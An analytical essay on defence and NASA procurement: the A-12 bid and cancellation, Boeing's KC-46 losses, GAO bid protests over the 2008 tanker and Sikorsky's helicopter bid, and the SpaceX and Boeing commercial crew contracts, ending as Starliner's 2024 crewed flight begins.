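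Before the award, the Los Angeles Times' *McDonnell Team Expected to Win Bomber Contract* reported that Northrop and Grumman's bid was "substantially higher", and the paper's *Collapse of A-12 Project Deflates Jet Contractors* (1991) later put the difference at $1 billion. If both bids were honest estimates of the same cost, the winners could expect theirs to be about $500 million too low.

The losing team also had more relevant experience. Northrop was developing the B-2 stealth bomber, and Grumman had been building carrier aircraft for the Navy for more than 50 years. By some accounts, which are hard to confirm, the Navy asked the team to lower its bid and the team refused, partly because Grumman remembered its original contract for the F-14 fighter. Grumman also had more recent reasons for caution. It had agreed to develop a new version of the F-14 for no profit and then lost $120 million,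 according to the Los Angeles Times article *No Bailout Is Foreseen on Defense Pacts*.

If firms that knew stealth and carrier aircraft would not commit to building the A-12 at the Navy's price, the Navy had good reason to find out why. But their caution did not prove that the winning bid was too low, because they were offering a different design and Northrop already had a large program. As Boger and colleagues found with missiles, busy firms may ask for more money to take the same risk.

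There is some evidence of a buy-in. Several subcontractors told the Los Angeles Times that McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics had pressed them to accept money-losing development contracts, implicitly promising that they could recover the money during production. H. R. Textron, which made hydraulic equipment, worked on the A-12 without payment, spending $15 million to $20 million of its own money. The two prime contractors may also have counted on production profits, but their contract capped the prices of the first production lots, so they would have had to recover most of a loss from later lots or contract changes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* instead describes overoptimistic contractors who misjudged how hard the aircraft would be to build. Both explanations may be partly right.

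The Navy's own expectation of the aircraft's cost is also disputed. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Defense Firms Plan $3-Billion Suit Over Pact* (1991) reported that the contractors would argue in court that the Navy had known the price was below the expected cost. They had an obvious reason to say this, and it raises the question of why they had signed. The Navy had at least received general warnings as early as 1985, when letters to senior Pentagon officials, including Navy Secretary John Lehman, predicted that fixed-price development contracts would end in costly failures.

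### An analyst finds the overrun

After the award, the Navy no longer had a rival team to question the contractors' account. It also kept the program so secret that the Pentagon's independent cost analysts could not do their routine checks. *The A-12 Cost Overrun* (Abba, 2026) describes what happened when they finally got access. Abba was the Pentagon's senior analyst for contract performance at the time, so he was defending his own office's work.

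In December 1989 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered a review of four aircraft programs, including the A-12. The cost office gained access to the A-12's data on 26 March 1990. One of its analysts promptly reported that the contract was a disaster, and the office soon concluded that costs would exceed the ceiling by at least $1 billion. The Navy's program manager and other officials found the analysis "compelling" but pointed out that the office had only just seen the data and knew little about the program.

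John Betti, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, telephoned the chief executives of both contractors on 13 April. General Dynamics said costs might exceed the ceiling by $100 million to $300 million, which the firms could absorb. McDonnell Douglas said costs would stay below it. The two partners were building the same aircraft under the same contract, so their disagreement was a reason to doubt both answers. Betti chose to believe the Navy and the contractors over an analyst he considered "a new kid on the block" on the A-12.

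According to GAO, Cheney told Congress on 26 April that the firms would complete development within the ceiling. On 31 May the Navy ordered six production aircraft for $1.198 billion. The next day the contractors admitted that the first flight would be late, that the aircraft would not meet some of its specifications, and that costs would exceed the ceiling by more than the firms could absorb.

The Navy's inquiry, led by its deputy general counsel, Chester Paul Beach, found that the existing controls could have revealed the problem if officials had used them properly. According to Abba, both contractors' cost-reporting systems were excellent and the analysts who read their reports saw the trend, but no manager relied on them. One admiral suppressed the bad news so that it would not distract a senior official from approving the program's next step. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that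 the $1 billion estimate never reached Cheney, but Abba writes that an official mentioned it to him at a briefing on 5 April.

### Whether the Navy needed its own estimate

The analysts' success in 1990 makes a good case for independent estimates, but they had two years of the contractors' actual spending to work with. An estimate made in January 1988 would have had to rely on the cost of earlier aircraft, few of which resembled the A-12.

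The closest comparison to the A-12 was probably the B-2. According to the Atlantic Council's *Defense Industrialist*, the A-12's contractors claimed after its cancellation that the government had withheld its "superior knowledge" of stealth bombers, gained from Northrop's work. If they were right, some officials knew enough in 1988 to question the low bid, but secrecy may have kept them from telling the people judging it.

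The government's estimates also tend to be too low. Gansler, Lucyshyn and Vorhis note in *Impact of Continuous Competition on Operations and Support Costs* (2011) that the costs of the Pentagon's major programs of 2007 had grown by an average of 26 percent over their initial estimates. But even a crude correction might have helped, since adding 26 percent to the A-12's target cost gives about $5.0 billion, which is above the ceiling price.

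An independent estimate would have been most useful alongside the two bids, where it could have helped the Navy judge whether the winners had bid too low or Northrop and Grumman too high. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) puts the actual overrun at $2 billion, twice the reported gap between the bids, which suggests that even the higher bid may have been too low. However, that overrun was on the winners' design, and nobody knows what Northrop and Grumman's would have cost.

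### The cancellation

Cheney refused to ask Congress for more money, and on 7 January 1991 the Navy terminated the contract for default, blaming the contractors for failing to perform. It had paid them $2.9 billion and received some parts and engineering drawings, but no A-12 ever flew.

The contract's fixed-price ceiling was meant to protect the Navy from this, but it could do so only as long as the contractors could afford the loss and were willing to finish the aircraft. The Pentagon then had to let both firms postpone repaying $1.3 billion because their finances were so weak. Eleanor Spector, the Pentagon's director of procurement, said in March 1991 that using a fixed-price contract for the A-12 had "again proven to be mistaken".

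The legal dispute over who owed what lasted more than two decades. Warwick reported that the Court of Federal Claims at one point awarded the contractors an extra $1.2 billion in damages. In 2007 the same court upheld the termination for default, according to the Department of Justice's *Court Rules in Government's Favor On Cancelled Navy Contract* (2007). After an appeals court agreed, Naval Technology put the contractors' debt at about $2.8 billion, including interest. But the litigation continued, and the government settled for much less. AIN's *20-Year Legal Battle Over Canceled A-12 Ends* (2014) reports that General Dynamics and Boeing, which had bought McDonnell Douglas, each agreed to provide $200 million in goods and services. Boeing's share included three electronic-warfare jets.

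The rulings decided who had broken the contract but left open whether the Navy should have signed it. In *A-12 termination sets harmful precedent for defense programs*, Fox argues that the Pentagon was wrong to use a fixed price for such uncertain work and then managed it badly. He is probably right about the fixed price. It gave the Navy less reason to worry about whether the bid was realistic, since the contractors would supposedly pay for any mistake.

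### Boeing's tanker

In 2008 the Air Force awarded a contract for refuelling tankers to Northrop Grumman and EADS, the parent company of Airbus, but a protest by Boeing overturned the award. In 2011 Boeing beat EADS to a fixed-price contract for the KC-46, a tanker based on Boeing's 767 airliner. Press reports at the time put Boeing's price about a tenth below the EADS bid.

A gap of that size would have given the Air Force little warning. It is smaller than the average gap between two honest bidders in the earlier example, and it suggests that the low bid was about 5 percent too low. The two tankers were also different aircraft, so some of the gap may have reflected real differences in cost.

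Boeing has lost more than $8 billion on the KC-46, according to Defense News' *Boeing reports $565M loss on KC-46 as firm looks forward to repricing* (2026). This is about $43 million for each of the 188 tankers the Air Force has ordered. The total includes the $565 million loss Boeing reported for the last quarter of 2025. The defence section of Boeing's results for the third quarter of 2026 mentions no new charge for the tanker (Boeing, 2026).

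Some of these losses have little to do with the estimate Boeing made in 2011. The company attributed the $565 million to higher supply-chain costs and extra production support at its factory in Everett, Washington. A news report quoted in Instapundit's *WOEING* links a $700 million loss in 2024 to a strike and to Boeing's decision to stop making the 767 freighter. Nobody could have reliably estimated these risks in 2011, but Boeing took them on by agreeing to prices for 13 production lots, the last of which the Air Force ordered only in November 2026.

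Kelly Ortberg, Boeing's chief executive, told investors in January 2026 that the KC-46 "has been a bad contract for the last decade". The Air Force plans to buy 75 more tankers from Boeing without competition, and Ortberg sees this as a chance to "reprice" and make money. The original bid may not have been a buy-in, but Boeing now has the opportunity a firm buying in would want, a large follow-on order with no rival bidder.

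Boeing is unlikely to recover the full $8 billion. The last 15 tankers cost $2.82 billion (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force buys final KC-46 lot under Boeing's original tanker deal*), or about $188 million each. To earn back $8 billion on 75 aircraft, Boeing would need an extra profit of about $107 million on each one, which would raise the price by more than half.

### Who bore the loss

Supporters of fixed-price contracts can point to the KC-46 as a success. Boeing underestimated the cost, and its shareholders lost more than $8 billion that taxpayers might otherwise have paid. Unlike the A-12 contractors, Boeing could absorb its loss, even while it was losing money on its Starliner spacecraft. If the Air Force cared only about the purchase price, an unrealistic bid hardly mattered.

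But the Air Force also needed working tankers on time. By November 2026, 15 years after the award, it had received 116 of the 188, according to *Final KC-46 Tankers Under Original Contract With Boeing Ordered By USAF* (Trevithick, 2026). Crews have had to work around faults in the camera system used to guide the refuelling boom for years. Boeing was supposed to start fielding a replacement in October 2025, but Trevithick reports a delay into 2028. *Pentagon orders 15 Boeing tanker aircraft for $2.82 billion* (UA.News), relaying another report, gives summer 2027. The boom is also too stiff to refuel some aircraft easily, particularly the A-10.

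Boeing pays to correct many of these faults, but its payments don't make up for the years of delay. Problems with the refuelling system and a shortage of spare parts limit how often the tankers are ready to fly. Meanwhile, the Air Force has to rely longer on KC-135s built in the 1950s and early 1960s. In May 2026 the Air Force and Boeing agreed on a plan, partly funded by the Air Force, to raise the KC-46's availability by more than 20 percent by 2030.

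It would be unfair to blame the low bid for all of this. A firm with a comfortable profit could also have designed a bad camera system, and the F-35 had long delays under different kinds of contracts. A firm that loses money on each aircraft has a reason to spend as little as it can on improvements, but Boeing has recently done the opposite. Ortberg described the $565 million loss as "a big gulp" the company took to invest in quality and deliver 19 tankers in 2026. He said reliable deliveries would put Boeing in a good position for the next order.

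The Air Force is using its order for 75 tankers to put pressure on Boeing. It says it won't finalise the purchase until Boeing has finished the new camera system and resolved other faults. The threat would be more convincing if another firm were ready to supply a tanker instead.

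## Boeing's protest over the Air Force tanker, 2008

On 29 February 2008 the Air Force chose a tanker from Northrop Grumman and EADS over Boeing's. The contract was the first in a plan to buy up to 179 aircraft for about $35 billion, according to Fairchild Air Force Base's *AF officials comment on GAO tanker bid decision*. Boeing filed a bid protest, a formal complaint that the buyer had broken the law or its own stated rules, and GAO upheld it in June. To inform the Air Force in this way, Boeing had to find mistakes in how the Air Force had reached its decision, but it did not have to fly anything or offer a new price.

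### How a protest works

GAO is best known for audits, but its lawyers have also ruled on disputed federal contracts since the 1920s. Only an "interested party" may file a protest. In a protest against a contract award, that means a firm that competed and could still win. The losing bidder first gets a debriefing, in which the buying agency explains its choice, and then has 10 days to protest.

The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 suspends work on the new contract while GAO considers the protest, provided it arrives in time, usually within 10 days of the award or five days of the debriefing. An agency can override this automatic stay if it urgently needs the work done. Without the stay, the winner could spend months hiring staff and ordering parts, and the agency would be reluctant to start again even if GAO found it had chosen wrongly.

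The agency has to hand over the relevant records of its evaluation, including material from the winner's proposal. These records contain trade secrets, so the protesting firm's managers and engineers cannot read them. GAO issues a protective order that gives access to lawyers and technical consultants who take no part in the firm's competitive decisions and who promise not to pass on what they learn. *Sikorsky Aircraft Corporation* (2023), GAO's decision in a later protest over an Army aircraft, shows how carefully the parties guard this access. GAO admitted 13 outside lawyers and eight consultants for Sikorsky. Its rival, Bell, objected to one consultant because his son worked for Sikorsky and might learn protected information at home. GAO admitted the consultant because his son had a fairly junior job in an unrelated area.

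The protective order gives a protest an advantage over other kinds of challenge. While a contest is running, a firm can only guess what its rival has offered and how the agency will score it. Afterwards, the order lets the firm's lawyers and consultants compare the winner's proposal with the agency's notes. The agency has no equal right to search the protester's files. When the Air Force asked Boeing for broad categories of documents, including some on how Boeing had interpreted the request for proposals, GAO refused because an agency may ask only for specific documents that it knows about.

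GAO must decide a protest within 100 days. It reviews whether the agency followed the law and its own stated criteria, whether its judgments were reasonable, and whether its records support them. It doesn't score the proposals again or decide which product is better. GAO upholds a protest only if the protester would have had a substantial chance of winning without the agency's error. It can only recommend a remedy, but it reports to Congress any agency that does not fully adopt one.

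This limited standard lets lawyers reach a defensible decision even though they know much less about tankers than Boeing or the Air Force, just as the judge in AI debate knows less than the debaters. It also means that a successful protest doesn't show that the buyer chose the worse product.

### An almost equal contest

Boeing had offered the KC-767, based on its 767 airliner, and Northrop the larger KC-30, based on the Airbus A330. The Air Force sorted the requirements in its request into three ranks. Nine "key performance parameters" mattered most, then "key system attributes", then everything else. A tanker had to reach a minimum, called the threshold, for each key performance parameter, and some parameters also had a more ambitious "objective".

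GAO's *The Boeing Company* (2008) shows how close the result was. The Air Force gave the two proposals identical ratings in all five areas of technical capability. It expected Boeing's tankers to cost $108.044 billion over their lifetime and Northrop's $108.010 billion, a difference of 0.03 percent. It preferred Northrop's KC-30 mainly because the plane could deliver more fuel and carry more cargo and passengers. It also had more confidence in Northrop's management of past contracts.

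Boeing protested on 11 March. Gordon (2008), GAO's deputy general counsel, told Congress in *Air Force Procurement* that Boeing added to its complaint seven times as the Air Force released more documents, and eventually made more than 20 main challenges. GAO held a five-day hearing, at which 11 Air Force witnesses testified. Boeing and Northrop could have called witnesses too, but neither did. GAO issued its decision on 18 June, 99 days after the protest.

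GAO upheld the protest on seven grounds:

1. The Air Force did not apply its own ranking of the requirements. In refuelling, most of Boeing's main advantages fell in the highest rank and most of Northrop's in the lowest. The Air Force had also asked for as many optional features as possible, but gave Boeing no credit for offering far more of them.
2. It gave Northrop credit for exceeding a refuelling objective, although the request ruled this out.
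3. It could not show that the KC-30 was able to refuel all its current aircraft using current procedures.
4. It told Boeing that the KC-767 fully met an objective for exchanging data, then changed its mind without saying so. Northrop, which had also fallen short, heard about the problem in time to respond.
5. It accepted Northrop's proposal even though Northrop would not commit to helping the Air Force set up its own major maintenance within two years of the first full-rate delivery. The Air Force called this an "administrative oversight", but Northrop later admitted that it was intentional.
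6. It estimated the cost of new buildings and other construction at air bases unreasonably.
7. It raised its estimate of Boeing's engineering costs without finding that Boeing's own figure was unrealistic.

GAO rejected many other complaints. Boeing had argued, for example, that the Air Force overrated the KC-30's cargo capacity and the larger space in which its refuelling boom could move, and underrated the risk in Northrop's plan to start production in Europe and gradually move it to Alabama. Boeing also disputed its poor marks for past management, the simulation that compared whole fleets of tankers, and several additions to its expected costs. Most of these were disagreements with the Air Force's judgment, and GAO found no basis for overruling it.

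Because the contract was so large, Boeing had little reason to leave out weak arguments. The Air Force would have learned much less from Boeing's complaints if an independent reviewer had not separated the strong ones from the weak.

### Credit for extra fuel

The request included a graph of how much fuel a tanker had to be able to deliver at various distances from its base. The minimum was 117,000 pounds at 500 nautical miles and 94,000 pounds at 1,000. The objective was to exceed the line on the graph. Under the request, firms would get no consideration for exceeding an objective.

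Both tankers exceeded the amount of fuel set in the objective, and the KC-30 exceeded it by more. The official who chose the KC-30 treated this as a key reason. The Air Force argued that the objective had no upper limit, so more fuel was always better. GAO replied that the wording was plain, and that a tanker that exceeded the set amount had met the objective and could earn no further credit.

Boeing could not have found this error during the competition. In two briefings, the Air Force told Boeing only that the KC-767 had "met" the objective, which fitted the company's reading of the rule. Boeing discovered the extra credit when it received an edited copy of the selection decision at its debriefing.

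The Air Force already knew how much fuel each aircraft could carry and how it had scored them, but Boeing's protest showed that its request had not made clear what it wanted. Boeing said that if it had known the Air Force valued extra fuel so highly, it would probably have offered a tanker based on its larger 777. The claim helped Boeing's case, so it deserves some suspicion, but the Air Force acknowledged that Boeing could have proposed such an aircraft. A bigger tanker would have cost more and needed more space on the ground, so Boeing needed to know whether the extra fuel would count before choosing a design.

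If Boeing was telling the truth, the error had also led the Air Force to compare the KC-30 with the wrong rival, and rescoring the same two proposals would not have shown whether a 777 tanker was better than either. GAO recommended that the Air Force amend its request for proposals if the request did not adequately state its needs, then ask for revised proposals.

### Errors in the lifetime cost

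Boeing also complained that the Air Force had understated the difference in construction costs. A larger and heavier aircraft, it argued, should need more work on runways, parking areas and buildings. While preparing its defence, the Air Force found five errors of its own. It had underestimated Northrop's costs by $122.5 million and overestimated Boeing's by $3.3 million. (One of the five turned out to concern repairs, not construction.) Correcting them reversed the order of the two totals, given here in billions of dollars:

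| | Boeing | Northrop | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 108.044 | 108.010 | Northrop by $34 million |
| After the five corrections | 108.041 | 108.133 | Boeing by $92 million |

Boeing's challenge gave the Air Force a reason to recheck the figures, which it apparently had not checked carefully enough before the award. Boeing therefore did not have to identify these five mistakes itself.

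GAO then found larger problems with the method. The Air Force had sent teams to four bases before it received the proposals, so the teams did not know basic facts such as how many seats each tanker would have. At one base, the team assumed about as many as on the older KC-10, which has 75, and concluded that the existing storage was adequate, but both new tankers had more seats. Another team could not tell whether a base would need a new battery shop, so it left the shop out of its estimate. The Air Force had also asked both firms what facilities they would need at Fairchild, in Washington state, but did not use their answers in the calculation.

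The Air Force then used the results from one base to estimate costs at six others, because each would have a similar number of tankers. Boeing pointed out that the chosen base had once housed bombers and so had much more infrastructure than the four reserve bases. For the other two bases, which were overseas, the Air Force added 10 percent. Its only support for this figure was one estimator's undocumented judgment.

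The dispute over engineering costs was less favourable to Boeing. The Air Force had repeatedly asked Boeing to justify its estimate for developing the tanker, and GAO agreed that it had failed to do so. But the Air Force then ran a computer simulation using possible cost growth rates of zero, 28 percent and 58 percent, and concluded that Boeing's engineering costs would probably grow by 36 percent. The two higher rates came from studies of whole weapons programs, whose costs can rise for reasons such as delays and changes in what the buyer wants. GAO saw no reason to think that these rates could be used to predict growth in engineering costs alone.

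GAO was right that this was a poor method. But Boeing's later losses on the KC-46 suggest the Air Force may have been right to doubt Boeing's figures, although the 2011 contract for that plane was different.

The reversal in total cost is probably weak evidence of which fleet would have been cheaper. The gap of $92 million is less than 0.1 percent of the total, far too small to estimate reliably over several decades. GAO noted that a small increase in the KC-30's fuel consumption would have changed its lifetime cost dramatically, and that the Air Force had not examined fuel consumption closely. The selection official had written that Northrop would have won even without the additions to Boeing's costs. GAO gave this statement little weight because no specific analysis supported it and it did not address the other errors.

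Only a firm that lost has a reason to protest, so the errors found in a protest tend to be ones that hurt the loser. The same evaluation may have contained mistakes that helped Boeing, but Northrop had already won and had no reason to look for them. The corrected figures are therefore less neutral than a fresh estimate would be.

### A question about speed

The most technical of Boeing's successful challenges concerned an emergency in which an aircraft coming in to refuel overshoots the tanker, and the tanker has to speed up and overtake it. The Air Force twice told Northrop that the KC-30's maximum operating speed was too low for this. Northrop proposed a change, and the Air Force accepted it.

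Boeing's lawyers obtained a statement from a retired Air Force pilot who had flown both existing types of tanker. He argued that the solution conflicted with the Air Force's own procedures, and GAO found support for his argument in the flight manuals. At the hearing, the leader of the technical evaluation said his team had relied on the A330's certified dive speed of 365 knots, well above its normal operating limit of 330. Under cross-examination, he admitted that he did not know how the two speeds were related. Aviation rules keep the operating limit well below the dive speed so that pilots do not reach the dive speed by accident. An Air Force structural engineer had warned in an e-mail that nobody had analysed how higher speeds would affect the aircraft.

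Boeing's protest gave the buyer important information. The Air Force had the manuals, the e-mail and Northrop's answer, but it apparently did not see that the answer was inadequate until Boeing's experts attacked it. GAO found only that the Air Force had not established that the KC-30 was fast enough, not that the plane was too slow. Settling that would have taken further analysis or a flight test.

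### The road to the 2011 award

GAO recommended that the Air Force reopen discussions and choose again. In July 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced a new round under the Pentagon's control, but in September he cancelled it and left the decision to the next administration. In February 2010 the Pentagon issued a new request with 372 mandatory requirements, which each tanker would either pass or fail. Price would largely decide between tankers that passed. Optional features would count only if the adjusted prices were within 1 percent of each other.

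Northrop withdrew in March 2010, saying that the new rules favoured Boeing's smaller aircraft. EADS then bid without Northrop. When Boeing won in February 2011, EADS decided not to protest, perhaps partly because the contest had involved so few judgments that there was little to challenge.

A drawback of the clearer 2010 rules was that extra capacity could help a bidder much less. In 2008 the Air Force had believed that the KC-30's extra capacity was worth having, and GAO found no fault with its view of the aircraft's cargo advantage. Replacing the first award had also taken three years. GAO took 99 days of that, and the Pentagon spent most of the rest canceling, redesigning and rerunning the contest.

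The Air Force could have avoided choosing between the firms by buying from both. Gansler and colleagues list the tanker among the Pentagon's missed opportunities for dual sourcing. They consider products with commercial equivalents especially suitable because a second production line adds little cost. Both tankers were based on airliners, so the argument is reasonable, though the Air Force would have had to train crews and stock parts for two types.

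### Sikorsky's failed protest

In December 2022 the Army chose Bell to develop the successor to its Black Hawk helicopter. Sikorsky, which makes the Black Hawk and had bid with Boeing, protested. Its parent company, Lockheed Martin, said the Army had not evaluated the proposals consistently to get the best value. Many people might have expected Sikorsky to have a strong case, because its evaluated price was $4.445 billion, compared with $8.087 billion for Bell.

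But the Army had rated Sikorsky's design unacceptable in one area, which was enough to rule it out. The Army wanted to be able to replace parts of the aircraft with other suppliers' products without redesigning the rest, so it asked each firm to "allocate system functions to functional areas of the system", meaning roughly to show which part of the aircraft would do what. Sikorsky thought this applied only to the top level of the system, but the Army meant the subsystems as well.

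Sikorsky's first proposal had included only some of this detail. The Army mentioned subsystems at least 20 times in its comments. Sikorsky then removed the detail from its final proposal instead of completing it. In April 2023 GAO ruled that the Army's reading of the request was reasonable and that Sikorsky's was not.

GAO also rejected the argument that Bell's proposal was unacceptable. It then dismissed Sikorsky's remaining complaints, including those about cost, without deciding whether they were right. Because Sikorsky's own proposal was unacceptable, Sikorsky could not have won and was no longer an interested party.

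This makes sense as a legal rule, because it stops firms with no chance of winning from delaying a contract. It is less helpful for informing the buyer, because Sikorsky's experts may still have known something useful about Bell's price or design. The Army said it could not fully judge whether Sikorsky's costs were realistic, because the design was not complete enough. The protest did not explain why one price was $3.6 billion lower than the other.

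Boeing and Sikorsky both complained that the buyer had misapplied its own request. Boeing won largely because the Air Force had departed from the request's plain wording or had no records to support its conclusions. The Army had repeatedly told Sikorsky about the detail missing from its proposal and could point to the passages that required it.

### How often protests succeed

Firms filed 1,688 cases with GAO in fiscal 2025, 6 percent fewer than the year before, according to Crowell & Moring's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Annual Report* (2025). GAO decided 380 on their merits and sustained 53, or 14 percent. GAO (2025) reports that it met the 100-day limit in every case. Covington's *GAO's Annual Bid Protest Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) attributes the fall to a disruption in federal purchasing early in 2025, which sharply reduced the number of contracts awarded.

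GAO sustained 53 protests, but protesters obtained some form of relief in 52 percent of cases, mostly because the agency agreed to correct something before GAO ruled. Bradley's *Inside GAO's 2025 Bid Protest Report* (2025) notes that "unreasonable rejection of proposal" appeared for the first time among the most common reasons for sustaining a protest.

The 52 percent does not mean that half of the protests exposed a serious mistake, because an agency may reopen an evaluation either when a protester has found an error or when a small correction is quicker than defending the case. It may then choose the same winner. The figures also count cases, and one purchase can produce several.

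RAND's *Assessing Bid Protests of U.S. Department of Defense Procurements* (Arena and colleagues, 2018) found that firms protested fewer than 0.3 percent of the department's contracts between fiscal 2008 and 2016. The number of protests rose over these years, but the share that brought some relief stayed fairly steady, which suggests that the growth did not come from frivolous complaints. Pentagon officials nevertheless told RAND that firms made too many weak allegations. Company representatives said that protests kept the system honest, and they blamed some protests on uninformative debriefings. Boeing, by contrast, got one of its best arguments from a detailed debriefing.

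### Rivals as police

The economists Robert Marshall, Michael Meurer and Jean-François Richard made the general case for protests in *The Private Attorney General Meets Public Contract Law* (1991). Officials who buy for the government spend other people's money, so they may favour a familiar supplier or do careless work, and their superiors often know too little about the product to notice. A losing bidder knows the product and has a strong reason to look for mistakes. Allowing it to protest makes it an unpaid inspector of the officials' work, and the prospect of a protest should make officials more careful even when nobody files one.

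Marshall and his colleagues also saw that the losing firm, as inspector, acts in its own interest and may accept money to stay silent. Suppose a contract would bring $10 million in profit and a protest has a 30 percent chance of overturning the award, after which each firm has an even chance of winning the rerun. The protest is then worth $1.5 million to the loser, or $1 million after $500,000 in legal fees. The winner stands to lose the same $1.5 million, plus perhaps $1 million from the delay. If the winner pays the loser $2 million to withdraw the protest, perhaps through a generous subcontract, both firms gain and the agency never learns whether the complaint was right. If firms expect such payments, they may also file weak protests to collect them.

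Fear of a protest can distort the evaluation too. Officials may spend too much time on paperwork or avoid criteria that need judgment, even when such criteria would get them a better product. The pass-or-fail requirements of the 2010 tanker contest look like an example of avoiding judgment, though they also made it clearer to bidders what the Air Force wanted.

Delay matters most when the need is urgent, but a buyer can plan for it. When Doug Bush, the Army's head of acquisition, announced Bell's victory, he said the Army had allowed time for a GAO review (Rosenberg 2023, Janes). A firm may also protest in order to cause delay. If the loser holds the old contract, the agency may have to extend it during the stay, so the firm earns money even if its protest has no chance.

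Congress has recently tried to discourage such cases. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, it raised the minimum value at which a firm can protest a Pentagon task order (an order under an existing umbrella contract) at GAO from $25 million to $35 million. It also asked GAO to propose a stricter standard for the evidence in a complaint and a way to make unsuccessful protesters pay the costs. In the act for fiscal 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to write rules for withholding up to 5 percent of its payments to an incumbent whose contract it extends during its protest. The firm would forfeit the money if GAO dismissed the protest as having no reasonable basis.

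The second change is better targeted than the first because it penalises firms that profit from delay without deterring those with a real complaint, while the higher threshold blocks good and bad protests alike. Making every unsuccessful protester pay would be riskier. Boeing could easily have afforded it, but small firms might keep quiet about real errors, especially since a firm must decide whether to protest before its lawyers have seen most of the agency's records.

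## SpaceX and Boeing as NASA's two crew carriers

NASA paid both SpaceX and Boeing to build capsules that would carry astronauts to the International Space Station. Boeing's outside lawyers and experts had seen parts of Northrop's proposal through Boeing's protest over the tanker, but SpaceX never got a comparable look at Boeing's capsule, Starliner. The competition did not expose the faults in Starliner's software and thrusters. But in 2024, when NASA no longer trusted Starliner to bring two astronauts home, it could bring them back in a SpaceX capsule.

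### Two prices for the same job

After NASA retired the Space Shuttle in 2011, it depended on Russian Soyuz capsules. It set up the Commercial Crew Program to buy rides from American firms that would own their spacecraft. In 2014, it awarded fixed-price contracts worth $4.2 billion to Boeing and $2.6 billion to SpaceX, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*. Each firm had to earn human-rating certification, NASA's formal approval to carry its astronauts, before it could fly up to six regular missions.

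NASA wanted two firms with unrelated designs so that a fault in one vehicle would not stop the other from flying. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 had grounded the only American crew vehicle for more than two years. NASA also hoped competition would restrain prices. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, said in September 2026 that commercial crew "was built around competition" from the beginning, according to WUSF's *NASA and Boeing committed to Starliner astronaut missions after capsule fixes*.

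Boeing's contract was worth about 60 percent more than SpaceX's. In 2019 NASA's inspector general estimated the price of a seat at $90 million on Boeing's Starliner and $55 million on SpaceX's Crew Dragon, which Boeing disputed. SpaceX's cargo capsule had been flying to the station since 2012, partly at NASA's expense, and this head start probably explains some of the difference. NASA had also judged Boeing's proposal stronger. SpaceX's low price in 2014 was therefore as hard to interpret as the winning bid for the A-12. The price became much better evidence in 2020, when SpaceX delivered a working spacecraft, though outsiders still can't tell how much the work cost the company.

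### What NASA could see of each design

NASA had to know both designs well enough to judge them, because a fixed price can shift cost overruns to the contractor but can't remove the danger to the crew. However, NASA had deliberately limited its own access to the designs. Before 2014 it had supported the firms largely through Space Act Agreements, which paid them for reaching milestones and left the design to them. The investigators who later reviewed Starliner wrote, in a passage reproduced in Zimmerman's *NASA on Starliner*, that NASA teams "were prohibited from providing feedback during key design phases". The teams also could not insist that a firm resolve the comments they did submit. As a result, NASA lacked the data to know which of Starliner's systems Boeing had fully qualified, meaning shown by testing to work in flight conditions.

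The 2014 contracts required NASA to certify each spacecraft, which gave it more authority, but its rights to data remained limited and it did not always use them. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General, for example, NASA never used its right to see data from Boeing's flight simulator training, so it did not fully analyse the failures in that training.

Zimmerman, a writer who favours private spaceflight, objects that SpaceX had the same freedom and built a capsule that works, so Boeing must be to blame. The comparison is fair, and Boeing's engineering explains why Starliner had faults, but NASA's hands-off approach helps explain why the agency accepted a spacecraft that still had them.

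SpaceX had hidden faults too. One of its capsules exploded on a test stand in April 2019, after a successful uncrewed flight to the station. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, said in 2019 that both firms had also relied on an Apollo-era NASA assumption about parachute loads. The assumption was wrong, and she said it delayed SpaceX by up to 18 months. Parachute tests revealed the error, which NASA could not have found by comparing the two capsules.

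### The 2019 test flight

Starliner first flew in December 2019, without a crew. It should have set its mission clock from its Atlas V rocket during the final countdown, but the software read the time too early and set the clock about 11 hours wrong. After leaving the rocket, the capsule therefore missed the engine burn that should have put it into a stable orbit, and its thrusters wasted propellant holding it steady for a different part of the mission. By the time controllers took over, it could no longer reach the station.

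Boeing's engineers then rechecked the rest of the software while Starliner was still in orbit, and found a second fault. Before re-entry the capsule discards its service module, the section that holds most of its engines. With this fault, the module would have fired the wrong thrusters after separating and could have struck the capsule. Boeing sent up a correction a few hours before landing.

Boeing had tested the software in segments because a complete simulated run from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours. John Mulholland, who ran the program for Boeing, acknowledged in 2020 that a longer joint test with the rocket's software would have revealed the missed engine burn. NASA could have found this fault without a rival contractor by asking whether Boeing had simulated the whole mission and refusing to launch until it had.

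### Which firm NASA watched

Steve Stich, NASA's manager for commercial crew, told reporters in July 2020 that the agency had spent more time on SpaceX's software because SpaceX used a newer development approach. He said NASA had perhaps not spent enough time on Boeing's more traditional approach. The inspector general's 2026 review supports part of this account, concluding that NASA was "initially overconfident in Boeing" because the firm had long experience in spaceflight and was using parts that had flown before. As a result, NASA accepted unrealistic launch and test schedules.

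NASA also seems to have examined the two firms' safety cultures differently. After the 2019 flight, NASA announced that it would interview a cross-section of Boeing's employees, from senior managers to technicians. According to press reports at the time, it had already done a full review of this kind at SpaceX but only a limited one at Boeing.

NASA watched SpaceX, the newcomer, more closely than Boeing on software, as its own manager, Stich, admitted. The evidence is weaker for the rest of the spacecraft. The inspector general found that NASA trusted Boeing too much, but that doesn't establish that it inspected SpaceX's hardware more thoroughly. Stich was also explaining an embarrassing failure, and it is easier to admit to misplaced attention than to a shortage of software experts.

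If he was right, the competition had the unwelcome side effect of dividing the time of NASA's engineers, who gave more of it to the firm they knew less well. A second supplier gives the buyer a second design to check, usually without doubling the number of people who can check it. If NASA had hired Boeing alone, its engineers would have had only Starliner to examine.

### Helium leaks and five failed thrusters

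Starliner reached the station on its second uncrewed flight, in May 2022. On 5 June 2024 it launched with the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams on a mission that NASA had planned to last eight to 14 days.

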